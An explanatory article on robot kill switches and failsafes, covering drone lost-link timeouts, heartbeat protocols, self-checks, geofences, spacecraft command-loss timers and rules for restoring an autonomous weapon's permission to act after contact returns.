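# On-board kill switches for robots: how a machine decides whether to stop when human contact is lost

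## What is an on-board kill switch?

An on-board kill switch is a mechanism on a robot that can stop the robot, or put it into a safer condition, without a command from a person. Drones, rockets, driverless cars, underwater vehicles and some weapons can carry one. These machines often work far from the people responsible for them, who supervise them over a radio or acoustic link that terrain, water, broken parts or an enemy can cut. If the link is cut, a stop command cannot reach the robot, so what it does next depends on its own equipment and on rules that engineers wrote before it set out.

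Suppose an operator is flying a survey drone by hand along a quarry face when it passes behind a ridge and the radio goes silent. The drone now has a lost link, which means it no longer receives valid signals from its operator. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual page for an open-source drone autopilot, describes a typical sequence for this case. At first the drone keeps flying with the last stick position it received. If the silence lasts longer than a limit the owner has set, the autopilot brings the drone to a hover and waits a few more seconds in case the radio reconnects or the operator switches to another flight mode. If neither happens, the drone carries out a reaction the owner has chosen in advance. It can keep hovering, fly back to its starting point, land where it is, or stop its motors at once. The most drastic option is flight termination, in which the autopilot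 turns off all its controllers and moves every output to a preset value, which may release a parachute. The owner can also disable the reaction.

### Who or what triggers the stop

Nobody at the quarry pressed anything, and this separates the on-board kill switch from two older devices.

The international standard for emergency stops, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override every other function of the machine. The stop must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself start the machine. According to the robot maker ABB's manual for one of its factory arms, the emergency stop cuts drive power to the joint motors and halts all moving parts. According to NASA's safety glossary, the switch or valve cuts power independently of the regular controls, so a fault in those controls cannot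 block it.

The ISO standard requires designers to build the emergency stop so that a person can decide to use it without considering the effects. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should hit the button immediately. That rule makes sense for a machine that is nearly always safer when it stands still. With a flying robot, somebody has to consider the effects of stopping, and has to do so in advance in case the operator loses contact.

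A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while a person keeps holding a handle, pedal or button, and stops it when the person lets go. Train cabs have long had them. The factory version is the enabling device, which a worker holds while standing within reach of a robot arm to program it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a three-position type that lets the arm move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. The arm stops if the worker releases the device or squeezes it hard, so the design covers someone who faints as well as someone who clenches a fist in alarm. Holding the device only permits the arm to move, and another control starts the motion.

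An on-board kill switch is software or a circuit in the robot that acts on what it measures. It most closely resembles a dead man's switch, but it responds to radio silence instead of a loosened grip. Silence is much harder to interpret. A released handle nearly always means that the person let go, whereas a silent radio may mean that the operator has collapsed, a hill is in the way, the transmitter has a flat battery, someone is jamming the signal, or the robot's receiver has broken. An on-board kill switch can also act while the operator is present and the link is working perfectly, for example when a drone flips over or crosses a geofence, a spatial boundary stored in its memory.

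One robot can have several of these devices, and they can conflict. NXP's *Safety*, a chip maker's set-up guide for drones that run the PX4 autopilot, recommends a kill switch on the pilot's controller and an automatic reaction to lost radio contact. In the guide's suggested configuration, the radio receiver also turns the drone off when the signal is lost, as a last resort against a fly-away, in which a drone leaves under power with nobody in control. The guide adds that the autopilot should be able to detect the loss itself and ignore the receiver's kill command. When the signal is lost, the receiver can cut the motors and the autopilot can fly the drone home, so the builder has to decide which response takes priority.

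People use the term "kill switch" loosely. In the PX4 manual, it means an emergency stop, a switch on the pilot's remote control that stops all the motors. The manual calls the automatic reactions "failsafes", and most of them keep the motors running while the drone hovers, returns or lands. Many systems called kill switches also bring the robot back or set it down without ever cutting its power. The broad sense of the term is still useful because the same equipment may select a hover on one day and a motor cut on another.

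### From silence to reaction

An on-board kill switch detects that human contact is lost, checks the robot's condition, and then chooses a reaction.

A robot usually detects lost contact by checking for a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's station sends at regular intervals. If no heartbeat arrives within a fixed period, called the timeout, the robot treats the link as lost. It cannot determine from the silence why contact ended.

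A lost connection also doesn't show whether the robot itself is working properly, so the robot next runs self-checks, which test its power, sensors, position, computers and software. To fly home, the quarry drone needs its own position, the location of home and enough charge for the trip. The ridge that blocked the radio might also have blocked signals from the navigation satellites. The operator's screen would show the same lost connection whether the drone had a full battery but no idea of its position, or an exact position but only two minutes of power left.

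In the last stage, the robot selects a fallback action, such as hold, return, land, stop or terminate. It follows a decision tree, a fixed set of conditions written before the mission that leads from the results of the checks to one action. Under the PX4 autopilot, for example, a drone that has lost both its operator's control and a good estimate of its position first tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a stored home position. If it can't, it tries to land, which requires only a local position estimate. If it has no position estimate at all, it simply descends. Each successive action requires less of the equipment to be working but gives less control over where the drone ends up.

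All three stages normally run on the robot's main computer, which can fail. Robots therefore often carry a watchdog, a timer that acts if the computer stops resetting it.

### Why an arm can stop and an aircraft cannot

A fallback action should end in a safe state, a condition in which the robot can stay without causing further harm. Some robots can reach a safe state more easily than others.

A fail-safe design responds to a failure by going to a safe state or remaining in one. Official definitions differ on whether this has to mean stopping. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail safe* as a way of terminating a system's functions that prevents damage. NASA asks for the ability to suffer a failure and still "safely terminate or control the operation", which allows a machine to keep operating under control. A fail-operational design keeps performing its function after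 a failure, usually because it has a spare for whatever broke. Spares add expense, weight and power consumption, and a design with enough spares to handle one failure may not be able to handle a second.

A factory arm is comparatively easy to make fail-safe. It stands on a fixed base, often behind a fence, so stopping it removes most of the danger. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* accordingly requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and a separate emergency stop, both of which halt all robot motion. Even for an arm, though, switching off is rarely all that a safe state requires. OSHA warns that an arm that relies on hydraulic pressure can drop on a worker when a line bursts, and it regards electric arms as safer and faster to shut down. The ISO standard notes that brakes and magnetic clamps may have to keep working during a stop, since a magnet that loses power drops its load.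 A summary published with the standard also distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from one that slows the machine under power and removes power only when it is at rest.

An aircraft has no comparable safe state while it is in the air. According to the PX4 manual, a quadcopter starts to fall if the pilot uses the kill switch in flight. A quadcopter can hover, but this drains the battery and only postpones the problem. A fixed-wing aeroplane cannot hover and has to circle. To reach a safe state, an aircraft has to fly to a place clear of people and land.

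In *Real-time systems*, a set of university lecture slides, Vardanega jokes that the only safe aeroplane is one that never takes off, then adds that such an aeroplane is not very reliable. By reliability he means continuity of service, which a designer can reduce by aiming for more safety. On a factory floor, that loss means a halted production line, but an aircraft in flight needs continued service to avoid crashing, so its safety depends partly on its reliability.

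The same problem affects individual components. The lecture slides *dependable architectures* (2017), on industrial automation, describe processors that detect their own errors and then switch their outputs to a preset state. Engineers often call these processors fail-safe, but according to the slides, the label holds only in a plant that can reach a safe state passively, without anything having to keep working. An error in such a processor leaves a metal press standing still, but it stops the propellers of a quadcopter that has no spare computer. To fail safely, an aircraft must therefore stay fail-operational at least until it has landed. A parachute relaxes this requirement somewhat because it gives the aircraft a passive way down, and PX4 suggests termination at the last battery level mainly for vehicles that have one.

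The rules for restarting differ for the same reason. Factory machinery is dangerous when it starts unexpectedly, so an emergency stop must hold until someone resets it, and the reset itself must not start the machine. On a PX4 drone, the motors start again if the pilot flips the kill switch back within five seconds. A press builder would consider this a serious defect, but it may save a drone whose pilot hit the switch by accident at a hundred metres.

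### Two ways to be wrong

An on-board kill switch can make two kinds of error. In a false trip, it shuts the robot down or takes another fallback action when nothing dangerous is wrong. In a failure to trip, it does not react when it should. *Dependable architectures* explains both in its discussion of plausibility checks, which compare a reading with what should be possible. A check may reject a legitimate situation that the programmer did not foresee, such as an aircraft flying below sea level over low-lying land. It may also accept a result that is plausible but wrong.

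Both errors can occur in devices without a computer. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a fatal heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the dead man's pedal pressed down. The device was designed to stop the train when the pedal was released, so it did not activate, and the train crashed.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the robot measures only a sign of danger. PX4, for example, has a check for a drone that is tumbling. It compares the drone's actual tilt with the tilt the autopilot commanded, and it trips if the difference stays above a set angle for longer than a set time, by default one second. A broken propeller produces a large difference, but so can a violent gust, and no setting removes both errors as long as some gusts look like some broken propellers. If the owner raises the angle or lengthens the time, fewer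 gusts will trip the check, but a drone that really is tumbling will fall further before the check trips, and near the ground it may hit first. Tighter limits detect tumbling sooner but let more gusts trip the check.

The same applies to the limit on radio silence. A momentary dropout can interrupt a healthy flight if the limit is short, but if it is long, a drone under manual control keeps following its last stick command until the limit runs out. At 10 metres per second, a ten-second limit means 100 metres of flight with nobody steering.

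Better information can reduce both errors. A vehicle that compares its wheel speed with its speed from satellite navigation can catch faults that neither reading would reveal alone. But the second sensor can also fail, and the comparison then raises an alarm about a vehicle that is running well. Ordinary testing also helps. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, tells the owner to move the throttle to idle on the bench and check that this normal movement doesn't trigger the lost-radio reaction.

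Some kill switches fail to trip because nobody filled in a setting. The PX4 autopilot can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to return. For many batteries, PX4 can estimate the remaining time only if the owner has entered the battery's capacity, which is blank by default. Without an estimate, PX4 never triggers this return and gives no warning, so the owner may wrongly believe the drone has this protection. A cruder check on the battery level remains, but it doesn't account for the distance home.

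The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each would do, which can change during a flight. When two satellite receivers on a PX4 drone disagree about its position, the autopilot reports the fault immediately if the motors are not yet armed. In flight, it reports the fault only if the disagreement lasts two seconds. A false alarm on the ground delays the owner by a few minutes, while one in the air may interrupt the mission or force a landing in a bad place. The tumbling check also varies during the flight, for the same reason. During take-off it is always active and stops the motors if the drone flips over. Higher up, where it would terminate the flight, the manufacturer leaves it off by default, and an owner who wants the parachute to open has to enable it before the flight.

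## How does a robot know that contact is lost or restored?

Drones that run PX4 or ArduPilot can detect a lost link by monitoring heartbeats sent in a common message format called MAVLink. Under MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, every component on the network, whether an autopilot, a camera or a laptop on the ground, regularly broadcasts a heartbeat with its identity, type and current state. On a radio link, components typically send one heartbeat per second and treat another component as disconnected after missing four or five of its heartbeats. MAVLink does not set either number because suitable values depend on the channel.

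Each heartbeat from the ground station resets a timer in the autopilot, which treats the link as lost if the timer reaches the timeout. The timeout has to cover several missed heartbeats because radios often lose messages. Suppose that interference destroys one heartbeat in ten at random. An autopilot that reacted to a single missing heartbeat would declare the link lost about every ten seconds. If it waited for five in a row to go missing, it would do so about once in thirty hours of flight. Real interference tends to come in bursts that often destroy several neighbouring heartbeats together, so five in a row would go missing more often than this.

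ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*, which covers fixed-wing aircraft, gives a default timeout of 10 seconds without a ground-station heartbeat. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives a default of 5 seconds for helicopters and multirotor drones. The developers wrote the advanced failsafe functions for the Outback Challenge, a drone competition whose rules prioritize keeping an aircraft inside its permitted airspace over saving it. To comply, the owner also sets a 1.5-second limit on loss of the pilot's radio control, after which the aircraft crashes by design.

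A drone can need more than one timer because it often has two links, one for the pilot's sticks and one for data from a ground station. PX4 has a separate timeout for each. A drone flying a stored route doesn't need the sticks, so PX4 lets the owner ignore the loss of the stick link in chosen flight modes.

A second timer, the reaction delay, sets how long the drone then hovers before it carries out its fallback action. PX4 suggests a longer delay for long-range flights, where brief dropouts are common. An owner who wants an immediate reaction can set the delay to zero.

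Silence counts as a loss of contact only if there was contact first. In ArduPilot's software for multirotor drones, the ground-station timer stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected, whatever the settings. This keeps the timer from constantly triggering falsely for pilots who fly without a laptop, but an owner who forgets to connect one takes off without this protection.

### What a heartbeat proves

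A heartbeat that reaches the drone shows only that messages can travel from the ground to the drone, not that they can travel back. ArduPilot warns that a ground station may report a lost connection while the aircraft is still receiving heartbeats. Electrical noise beside the laptop or a weak transmitter on the aircraft could cause this. The operator, looking at a frozen screen, may assume that the aircraft has turned for home when it is still continuing its mission. If the fault lies in the other direction, the aircraft turns for home while the operator's screen shows nothing wrong.

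One remedy is for each heartbeat to report the state of the return path. In NGCP's *Commands*, the documentation of a small vehicle project, each heartbeat from the ground station has a field for the connection quality at the station's end. A vehicle that receives a heartbeat marked "poor" can infer that its transmissions are not getting through. If it receives no heartbeat, it can infer that the path from the ground has failed.

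Heartbeats from another device can also hide a lost connection to the autopilot. One user on the ArduPilot forum reported such a case in *Mavlink-router still sends heartbeat even when disconnected from flight controller*. A small computer on the vehicle relayed messages between the autopilot and the ground station. When the cable to the autopilot failed, the relay kept sending its own heartbeats, so the ground station still showed the vehicle as connected.

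The same problem can arise at the sending end. MAVSDK is a software library for writing programs that communicate with drones. According to MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, the library sends heartbeats for as long as it is loaded, even if the program using it has frozen. An autopilot therefore keeps receiving normal heartbeats from a ground program that can no longer send it commands.

MAVSDK can keep sending heartbeats after the program using it has frozen. The library has a watchdog that guards against this, but it is off by default. When it is on, the library stops sending heartbeats if the program stops calling a particular function at regular intervals. The programmer has to put that call in a part of the program that would freeze along with the rest, because a separate timer could keep making the calls after the rest had frozen. MAVLink's documentation warns against the same mistake in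 any component.

The watchdog can itself cause false trips. MAVSDK checks once a second whether a recent call has arrived, and if the call is slightly late, it skips a heartbeat. If this keeps happening, the autopilot may treat a working program as lost. MAVSDK therefore sets a minimum timeout of two seconds and advises programmers to make the call at least twice in each timeout period. Late heartbeats can also cause disconnections without a watchdog. In *Incoming MAVLink data handling*, a thread on the PX4 forum, a developer traced repeated disconnections to once-a-second heartbeats that reached the ground station a fraction of a second late.

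The operator may have walked away from the laptop even if the program is running and the link works in both directions. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article on drone warfare, lists three assumptions behind human control: a communications link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare. A heartbeat tests only the link. To test attention, the system has to ask the person to do something, as a dead man's switch does, but the Waterfall train crash showed that an unconscious person's body can keep such a device from triggering. An operator who is awake but overwhelmed by requests would also pass the test.

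### Timers that wait for days

Spacecraft use the same method with a much longer time limit. A command-loss timer restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a command from Earth. If the timer runs out, the flight computer responds as if an onboard fault were blocking reception and takes steps meant to clear it, such as rebooting or switching to a spare radio.

NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023) describes how a command-loss timer restored contact with CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft orbiting the Moon. The spacecraft stopped receiving commands on 26 January 2023, but it stayed on course and kept sending data that showed controllers it was healthy. On 6 February the timer rebooted it, and two-way contact returned. Its operator, Advanced Space, reported in *CAPSTONE Mission Demonstrating Utility and Resilience at the Moon* that the on-board protection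 had worked as designed. The company still planned to change its procedures to recover faster from similar faults.

CAPSTONE could wait eleven days because it was coasting in a predictable orbit, but a drone couldn't wait that long. They also react differently because they usually lose contact for different reasons. A drone often loses contact because of where it is, so flying somewhere else may help. A spacecraft in open view of Earth is more likely to have a fault in its own equipment, which a reboot may clear.

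A command-loss timer can't distinguish a broken receiver from a transmitter that isn't sending. NASA's twin STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun, had a timer that restarted them after three days without a command, and engineers could not change that limit. The spacecraft were due to pass behind the Sun, where no command would reach them for more than three months. The timer would therefore restart them every three days even though they were healthy, so the engineers had to make sure beforehand that the spacecraft could tolerate the repeated restarts.

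For the test on STEREO-B, controllers sent no commands so that the timer would expire on 1 October (NASA, 2014). They lost contact with the spacecraft during the test, and NASA did not detect its signal again for 22 months. During the search, controllers again stopped transmitting, this time for three days, to let the timer reset the spacecraft (NASA, 2014). They could try this without knowing whether STEREO-B could receive commands, because the timer's reset doesn't need a working receiver.

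### How long to wait

A simple model quantifies the trade-off between false trips and distance travelled without contact. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements from a real link.

Suppose that harmless outages begin at an average rate of r per hour. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m seconds, which means that short outages are common and long ones progressively rarer. The share of outages that last longer than a timeout of T seconds is then exp(−T/m). A robot moving at v metres per second therefore has:

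- false trips per hour = r · exp(−T/m)
- distance travelled before reacting = v · T

With six outages per hour, a mean length of two seconds and a speed of 20 metres per second, the model gives these results:

| Timeout | False trips per hour | Distance before reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2.83 | 30 m |
| 3 s | 1.34 | 60 m |
| 5 s | 0.49 | 100 m |
| 10 s | 0.04 | 200 m |

With a three-second timeout, the robot trips falsely more than once an hour. A ten-second timeout reduces this to about once in 25 hours, but the robot then travels 200 metres before reacting to a real loss of contact. Each additional second removes about 39 per cent of the remaining false trips and adds 20 metres of travel. The model has no optimal timeout, so the designer has to decide how much extra distance to accept in exchange for fewer false trips.

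The rate of false trips depends heavily on the mean length of an outage. If outages last four seconds on average instead of two, a ten-second timeout produces about 0.49 false trips per hour, twelve times as many. The exponential distribution may also be a poor fit. A drone that flies behind a ridge once per lap will lose contact for about the same time on each lap, and a timeout slightly shorter than that will trip every time. An owner who has recorded the outages on the actual route can choose a better timeout than the default.

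PX4's separate reaction delay avoids part of the trade-off. Suppose the drone stops and hovers after three seconds of silence, then waits another seven before turning for home. In the model, it flies only 60 metres plus its braking distance without contact. It interrupts its work to hover 1.34 times per hour but abandons the flight only 0.04 times per hour. This delay suits a robot that can pause easily, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle while it waits, which requires clear airspace.

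How much that distance matters also depends on the flight mode. A drone under manual control covers it with nobody steering. On a stored route, the autopilot keeps steering, and the operator loses only the ability to intervene. This is a reason to tolerate a longer gap in signals from a ground station than from the pilot's sticks.

### When the signal comes back

ArduPilot can respond to a restored link in two opposite ways. With the functions written for the Outback Challenge, the aircraft normally resumes its mission where it left off. With the standard reaction to losing the ground station, a multirotor drone stays in its fallback mode after the heartbeat returns. If it was flying home, it continues to do so until the pilot selects another mode. If the mode switch is already in the desired position, the pilot has to move it away and back.

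The multirotor behaviour is an example of latching, in which a system stays in its triggered state until someone deliberately resets it. Latching prevents the drone from changing course just as the operator has understood what it is doing. But an outage of a few seconds can then end a flight that could safely have continued, unless the operator notices that the link is back and intervenes.

Automatic resumption can trap a robot in a loop. Suppose the quarry drone loses contact behind the ridge, climbs and heads for home. The radio works again once the drone is above the ridge. If the drone then resumes its mission, it flies back behind the ridge and loses contact again. It could repeat this until its battery ran low.

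Owners who use the Outback Challenge functions can set how many communication losses the aircraft may have and still return to its mission. After the first loss, another counts only if it comes at least 30 seconds after the previous one, so a few seconds of flickering contact can't use up the whole limit. If an aircraft loses contact at noon, again 15 seconds later, and once more at 12:05, only two losses count. ArduPilot also lets the owner turn off automatic resumption, so that the aircraft completes its lost-link route even after contact returns.

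If a satellite positioning fault clears while a PX4 drone is still holding its position, the drone resumes its mission. Once it has started to return or land, it continues even if the fault clears. After detecting a failed motor, PX4 keeps the motor marked as failed until the vehicle disarms. The autopilot may have responded to the failure by stopping that motor, which would then draw the expected current of zero and appear healthy. The climbing quarry drone has a similar problem, since its radio recovered only because the drone had stopped its task.

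Hysteresis is a compromise between immediate resumption and full latching. It makes the condition for leaving a state stricter than the condition for entering it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might switch the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that it doesn't click on and off when the temperature hovers around 20. For a radio link, the stricter condition can be a length of time. An older list of PX4 settings, in a copy hosted by TU Wien, includes a "datalink regain time threshold", which the owner could set to any value up to 30 seconds. After a loss, the autopilot cleared its lost-link flag only when the link had been healthy for that long.

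### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues for a strict form of hysteresis in an autonomous weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input. He gives the example of a loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it looks for a target) whose data link drops while its navigation and sensors are also deteriorating. The software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then the link returns for a moment, or one clean position reading arrives. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, either event restores full permission.

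Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". A permission should lapse as soon as one of its mandatory conditions fails. It should return only after valid evidence has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these, depending on the mission. Without such a rule, he expects "permission flapping", in which permission to attack switches on and off as the weapon's readings hover around a threshold. An enemy who noticed this could use short bursts of interference to influence when the weapon was allowed to fire.

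He asks designers to list in advance what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking. A restored permission should also remain tied to the evidence that restored it, so that if the target track or the software version changes before the weapon acts, the permission lapses and has to be re-established. Testers should plot the weapon's permissions over time during a simulated attack and check whether any return too early.

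The delay under this rule depends on the quality of the link. Suppose a weapon needs 30 seconds of uninterrupted contact before it regains a permission. On the link modelled above, with six two-second outages per hour, it would usually regain the permission about 31 seconds after contact returned. Even if every outage removed the permission immediately, the weapon would be restricted for only about three minutes of each hour.

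The wait grows steeply on a flickering link. If the clean stretches between outages last ten seconds on average, and vary at random in the same way as the outages, the expected wait for 30 clean seconds is nearly four minutes. Requiring 60 clean seconds would raise it to about 80 minutes. An enemy with a jammer could extend even the 30-second wait indefinitely by sending one short pulse every 29 seconds. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He uses this to argue against restoring permission too readily, but the same pulses could also prevent a weapon that waits for a long clean stretch from ever regaining permission.

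Oktenli considers a version of this objection, that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to keep an area safe from attack. He replies that giving the weapon full permission based on poor evidence doesn't defeat the jamming either. He proposes deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do in a degraded state. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. It might even keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent on-board sensors agree.

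This reply works best when the weapon can do something useful while it waits. A reconnaissance drone can still collect pictures during four minutes when it can't fire, but a short-range defensive system may be destroyed in that time, and Oktenli accepts that such a system needs a different recovery rule. An earlier article for the Modern War Institute gives more weight to continuing the mission. It proposes giving machines a version of the commander's intent, a statement of the required result and the main tasks, so that they can carry on when jamming cuts them off. The two proposals are compatible if the intent specifies what evidence each action requires, but the article's priorities favor a shorter waiting period than Oktenli's.

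There is little experimental evidence on how long a signal should stay clean before a robot's authority returns. In *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments*, Oktenli (2026) describes a drone design with four graded levels of authority. He tested it in a browser-based simulation, recording 250 runs across five scenarios, including false satellite signals and loss of radio contact. The simulated drone detected a collapse in the reliability of its sensors in less than 200 milliseconds and changed its level of authority in about 150 milliseconds. These timings come from a simulated clock and measure how quickly a machine can drop or change its authority, so they don't help a designer choose between a 10-second and a 60-second wait before restoring it.

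The rule also applies only partly to ordinary drones. A weapon that loses permission to fire keeps flying, so responding immediately to every dropout does little harm in many missions. But an immediate response can interrupt a drone's landing. ArduPilot therefore has an option that makes an aircraft already on its return path ignore a new loss of contact with the ground station. Otherwise, the aircraft could break off its approach and start the landing sequence again.

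## What does the robot check about itself?

A robot runs some self-checks once, before the mission, and repeats others while it moves. The early checks can be strict because a false alarm on the ground only causes a delay. They can also rely on the robot being still. A gyroscope, which measures how fast a drone is turning, should read zero when the drone is still, so the autopilot can treat any other reading as an error and subtract it from later measurements.

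ArduPilot's *Pre-Arm Safety Checks* lists more than a hundred problems that prevent the autopilot from arming, which means enabling the motors. Some are disagreements between two instruments that should give the same reading, and others are readings outside a permitted range. These are a few of them:

| What the autopilot measures | When it refuses to arm | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two accelerometers | They differ by 0.75 m/s² | Poor calibration, or electronics still warming up |
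| Two gyroscopes | They differ by 5 degrees per second | The drone moved during calibration |
| Two satellite receivers | Their positions differ by 50 m | Poor view of the sky, radio interference |
| Satellite position and the autopilot's own estimate | They differ by 10 m | Poor satellite signal |
| Compass | The magnetic field is too strong or too weak | Metal nearby or in the frame |
| Supply voltage to the autopilot | Outside 4.3 to 5.8 volts | Faulty power supply |

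A pass on the ground doesn't last. Batteries drain, buildings block satellites and propellers break, so the autopilot has to keep measuring in flight.

### Power

The simplest battery check compares voltage or remaining charge with a fixed limit. On fixed-wing aircraft, ArduPilot reacts when the voltage stays below the limit for more than 10 seconds. The delay matters because voltage drops while the motors draw a heavy current, as in a steep climb, and recovers afterwards. For remaining charge, the manual suggests a limit of 20 per cent of full capacity. The owner can add a second, lower limit with a more urgent reaction, such as landing instead of flying home.

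The distance-aware check described earlier sends a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to return. PX4 computes the remaining time from the battery's charge, capacity and average current. It computes the return time along the planned route, including the climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin the owner can set.

Suppose a drone with a 5,000 mAh battery draws 20 amps on average and flies home at 10 metres per second. Climbing, descending and landing take another minute, and the owner has set a margin of 10 per cent plus 30 seconds. From 2,400 metres away, the return takes five minutes, or six with the margin. Six minutes at 20 amps uses 2,000 mAh, so the drone has to turn back with 40 per cent of its charge left. At 600 metres, it can keep working until 18 per cent is left. A fixed limit of 20 per cent would be about right at 600 metres, but at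 2,400 metres it would leave the drone with three minutes of power for a five-minute flight.

The result depends on the current staying near its average. If a headwind on the way back raises the current to 25 amps, the 2,000 mAh lasts 4.8 minutes. That is twelve seconds too short for the flight home, even if the wind doesn't slow the drone. An old or cold battery may also hold less than its rated capacity. On a drone with several batteries, PX4 goes by the battery with the least time left. Once the return has begun, it continues even if the estimate improves.

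### Position

An autopilot works out the drone's position with a program called an estimator, which predicts movement from the accelerometers and gyroscopes, then corrects the prediction with satellite, compass and pressure readings. Before take-off, PX4 reports that the estimator has failed its internal checks if the predicted speed, heading or height differs too much from the next reading.

In flight, the most obvious fault is a lost satellite fix. Software projects set very different time limits for it, and even one project may use several. ArduPilot's functions for the Outback Challenge make the aircraft react when every receiver has been without a fix for three seconds. ArduPilot's standard software for fixed-wing aircraft waits 20 seconds and then switches to dead reckoning, which works out the aircraft's position from its last known position and its movement since.

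Dead reckoning becomes less accurate over time, and does so quickly with accelerometers alone. A constant error of b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With b = 0.05 m/s², the aircraft is 10 metres out after 20 seconds, 90 metres after a minute and 2,250 metres after five minutes. An airspeed sensor slows the growth of the error. An aeroplane that measures its airspeed correctly but misjudges the wind by 3 metres per second is 900 metres out after five minutes.

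PX4 therefore limits the time since any sensor last directly measured speed or horizontal position. Airspeed sensors and downward cameras that track the ground both count. For hovering drones, PX4 also limits the likely error that the estimator calculates for itself. An aeroplane with a working airspeed sensor never exceeds the time limit, however uncertain its position becomes, so it has a separate accuracy check. If the aeroplane fails that check while flying a mission or holding its position, PX4 triggers a reaction. Otherwise, it only warns the pilot.

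A receiver can also keep a fix but report the wrong position, which a second receiver can expose. By default, PX4 treats two receivers as inconsistent if their positions differ by more than 5 metres horizontally or 10 metres vertically, after allowing for the distance between their antennas. This comparison shows that at least one receiver is wrong, but not which one.

### Fences and height limits

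A geofence check compares the robot's estimated position with a stored boundary. A keep-in fence surrounds the area where the robot may operate, while a keep-out fence surrounds a place it must avoid, such as an airport. For a circular fence, the robot only has to compare its distance from the centre with the radius. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes the usual method for polygons, which take more work. The software draws an imaginary straight line outwards from the drone and counts how many sides of the polygon it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside, because a line that starts inside has to leave once more than it enters.

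On a drone built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, Vagal and colleagues found that this calculation took an average of about 0.27 seconds to detect a violation. At 12 metres per second, the drone travels more than 3 metres in that time.

ArduPilot adds limits on the straight-line distance from the point where the aircraft armed and on pressure altitude, which is the height a barometer indicates when set to a reference pressure. Aircraft that share airspace use the same reference, normally the day's air pressure at sea level, so that their altimeters agree. The owner has to enter that pressure on the day of the flight. Near sea level, an error of one millibar shifts the indicated height by about 8 metres. If the value is 10 millibars too low, the aircraft can climb about 80 metres above its limit before the check trips. If it is 10 millibars too high, the check trips about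 80 metres below the limit, and under the competition settings the aircraft then deliberately crashes.

If the barometer is unhealthy for five seconds, ArduPilot terminates the flight by default. The owner can choose to rely on satellite height instead, so that a single sensor fault doesn't end the flight. Satellite height is less accurate, so a margin is added, and the margin suggested for ArduPilot is 200 metres. Under the 2014 competition's ceiling of 914 metres, an aircraft whose barometer had failed could continue only while its satellite height was below 714 metres, which reduced its height range by more than a fifth.

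### Stopping before the fence

A simple fence check trips only after the robot has crossed the line, and a moving robot needs room to stop. If it brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels

stopping distance = v²/2a.

A robot travelling at 12 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² takes 24 metres to stop. Doubling its speed to 24 m/s quadruples the stopping distance to 96 metres.

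PX4 uses this formula in its advice on two-layer fences. The outer layer, the emergency geofence, can trigger a severe reaction such as termination. The inner layer, the contingency geofence, triggers a milder one such as a hover or a return. The gap between them should be at least the stopping distance, and PX4 advises making it wider to allow for the delay before braking, a tailwind and position errors. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so its gap has to be at least the radius of the circle it flies while waiting. The contingency layer applies only horizontally, so there is none below the maximum altitude.

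Keeping a gap between the drone and the fence makes part of the permitted area unusable for normal flight. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a fixed distance from the fence as a setting that trades safety against efficiency. A fixed gap must be wide enough for the drone's highest speed, so it is wider than necessary when the drone flies slowly.

NASA's Safeguard, a separate unit that enforces a fence without relying on the autopilot, adjusts its warning distance during the flight. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a test in which an eight-rotor drone flew at 8 metres per second towards a keep-out zone over a road junction. The unit issued a warning and the drone backed away, then tried to resume its route. It approached more slowly on its next two attempts, and each time Safeguard let it come closer before issuing the warning.

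*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) describes another way to use the available space. The drone's software calculates whether braking now would still slow the drone to 0.1 metres per second before the boundary. The pilot has almost complete control when there is plenty of room, and the software takes over more as the room shrinks. The braking manoeuvre also moves the drone away from the boundary, because stopping there would leave the pilot with no control.

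### Where a dead drone lands

All these distances assume that the drone can brake. If its autopilot has failed, the last resort may be to cut the motors, and the drone then keeps moving sideways as it falls. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (Afman, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a drone designed to give experiments a few seconds of weightlessness by following the path of a thrown ball. The drone had to stay inside its geofence even after a failure, so the team defined a "critical volume", the largest region in which the motors could be cut without the drone falling outside the fence. A separate system would cut the power as soon as the drone left this region. If the drone strayed out of a much narrower cone around the planned path, it would abandon the manoeuvre and return to the start of the path.

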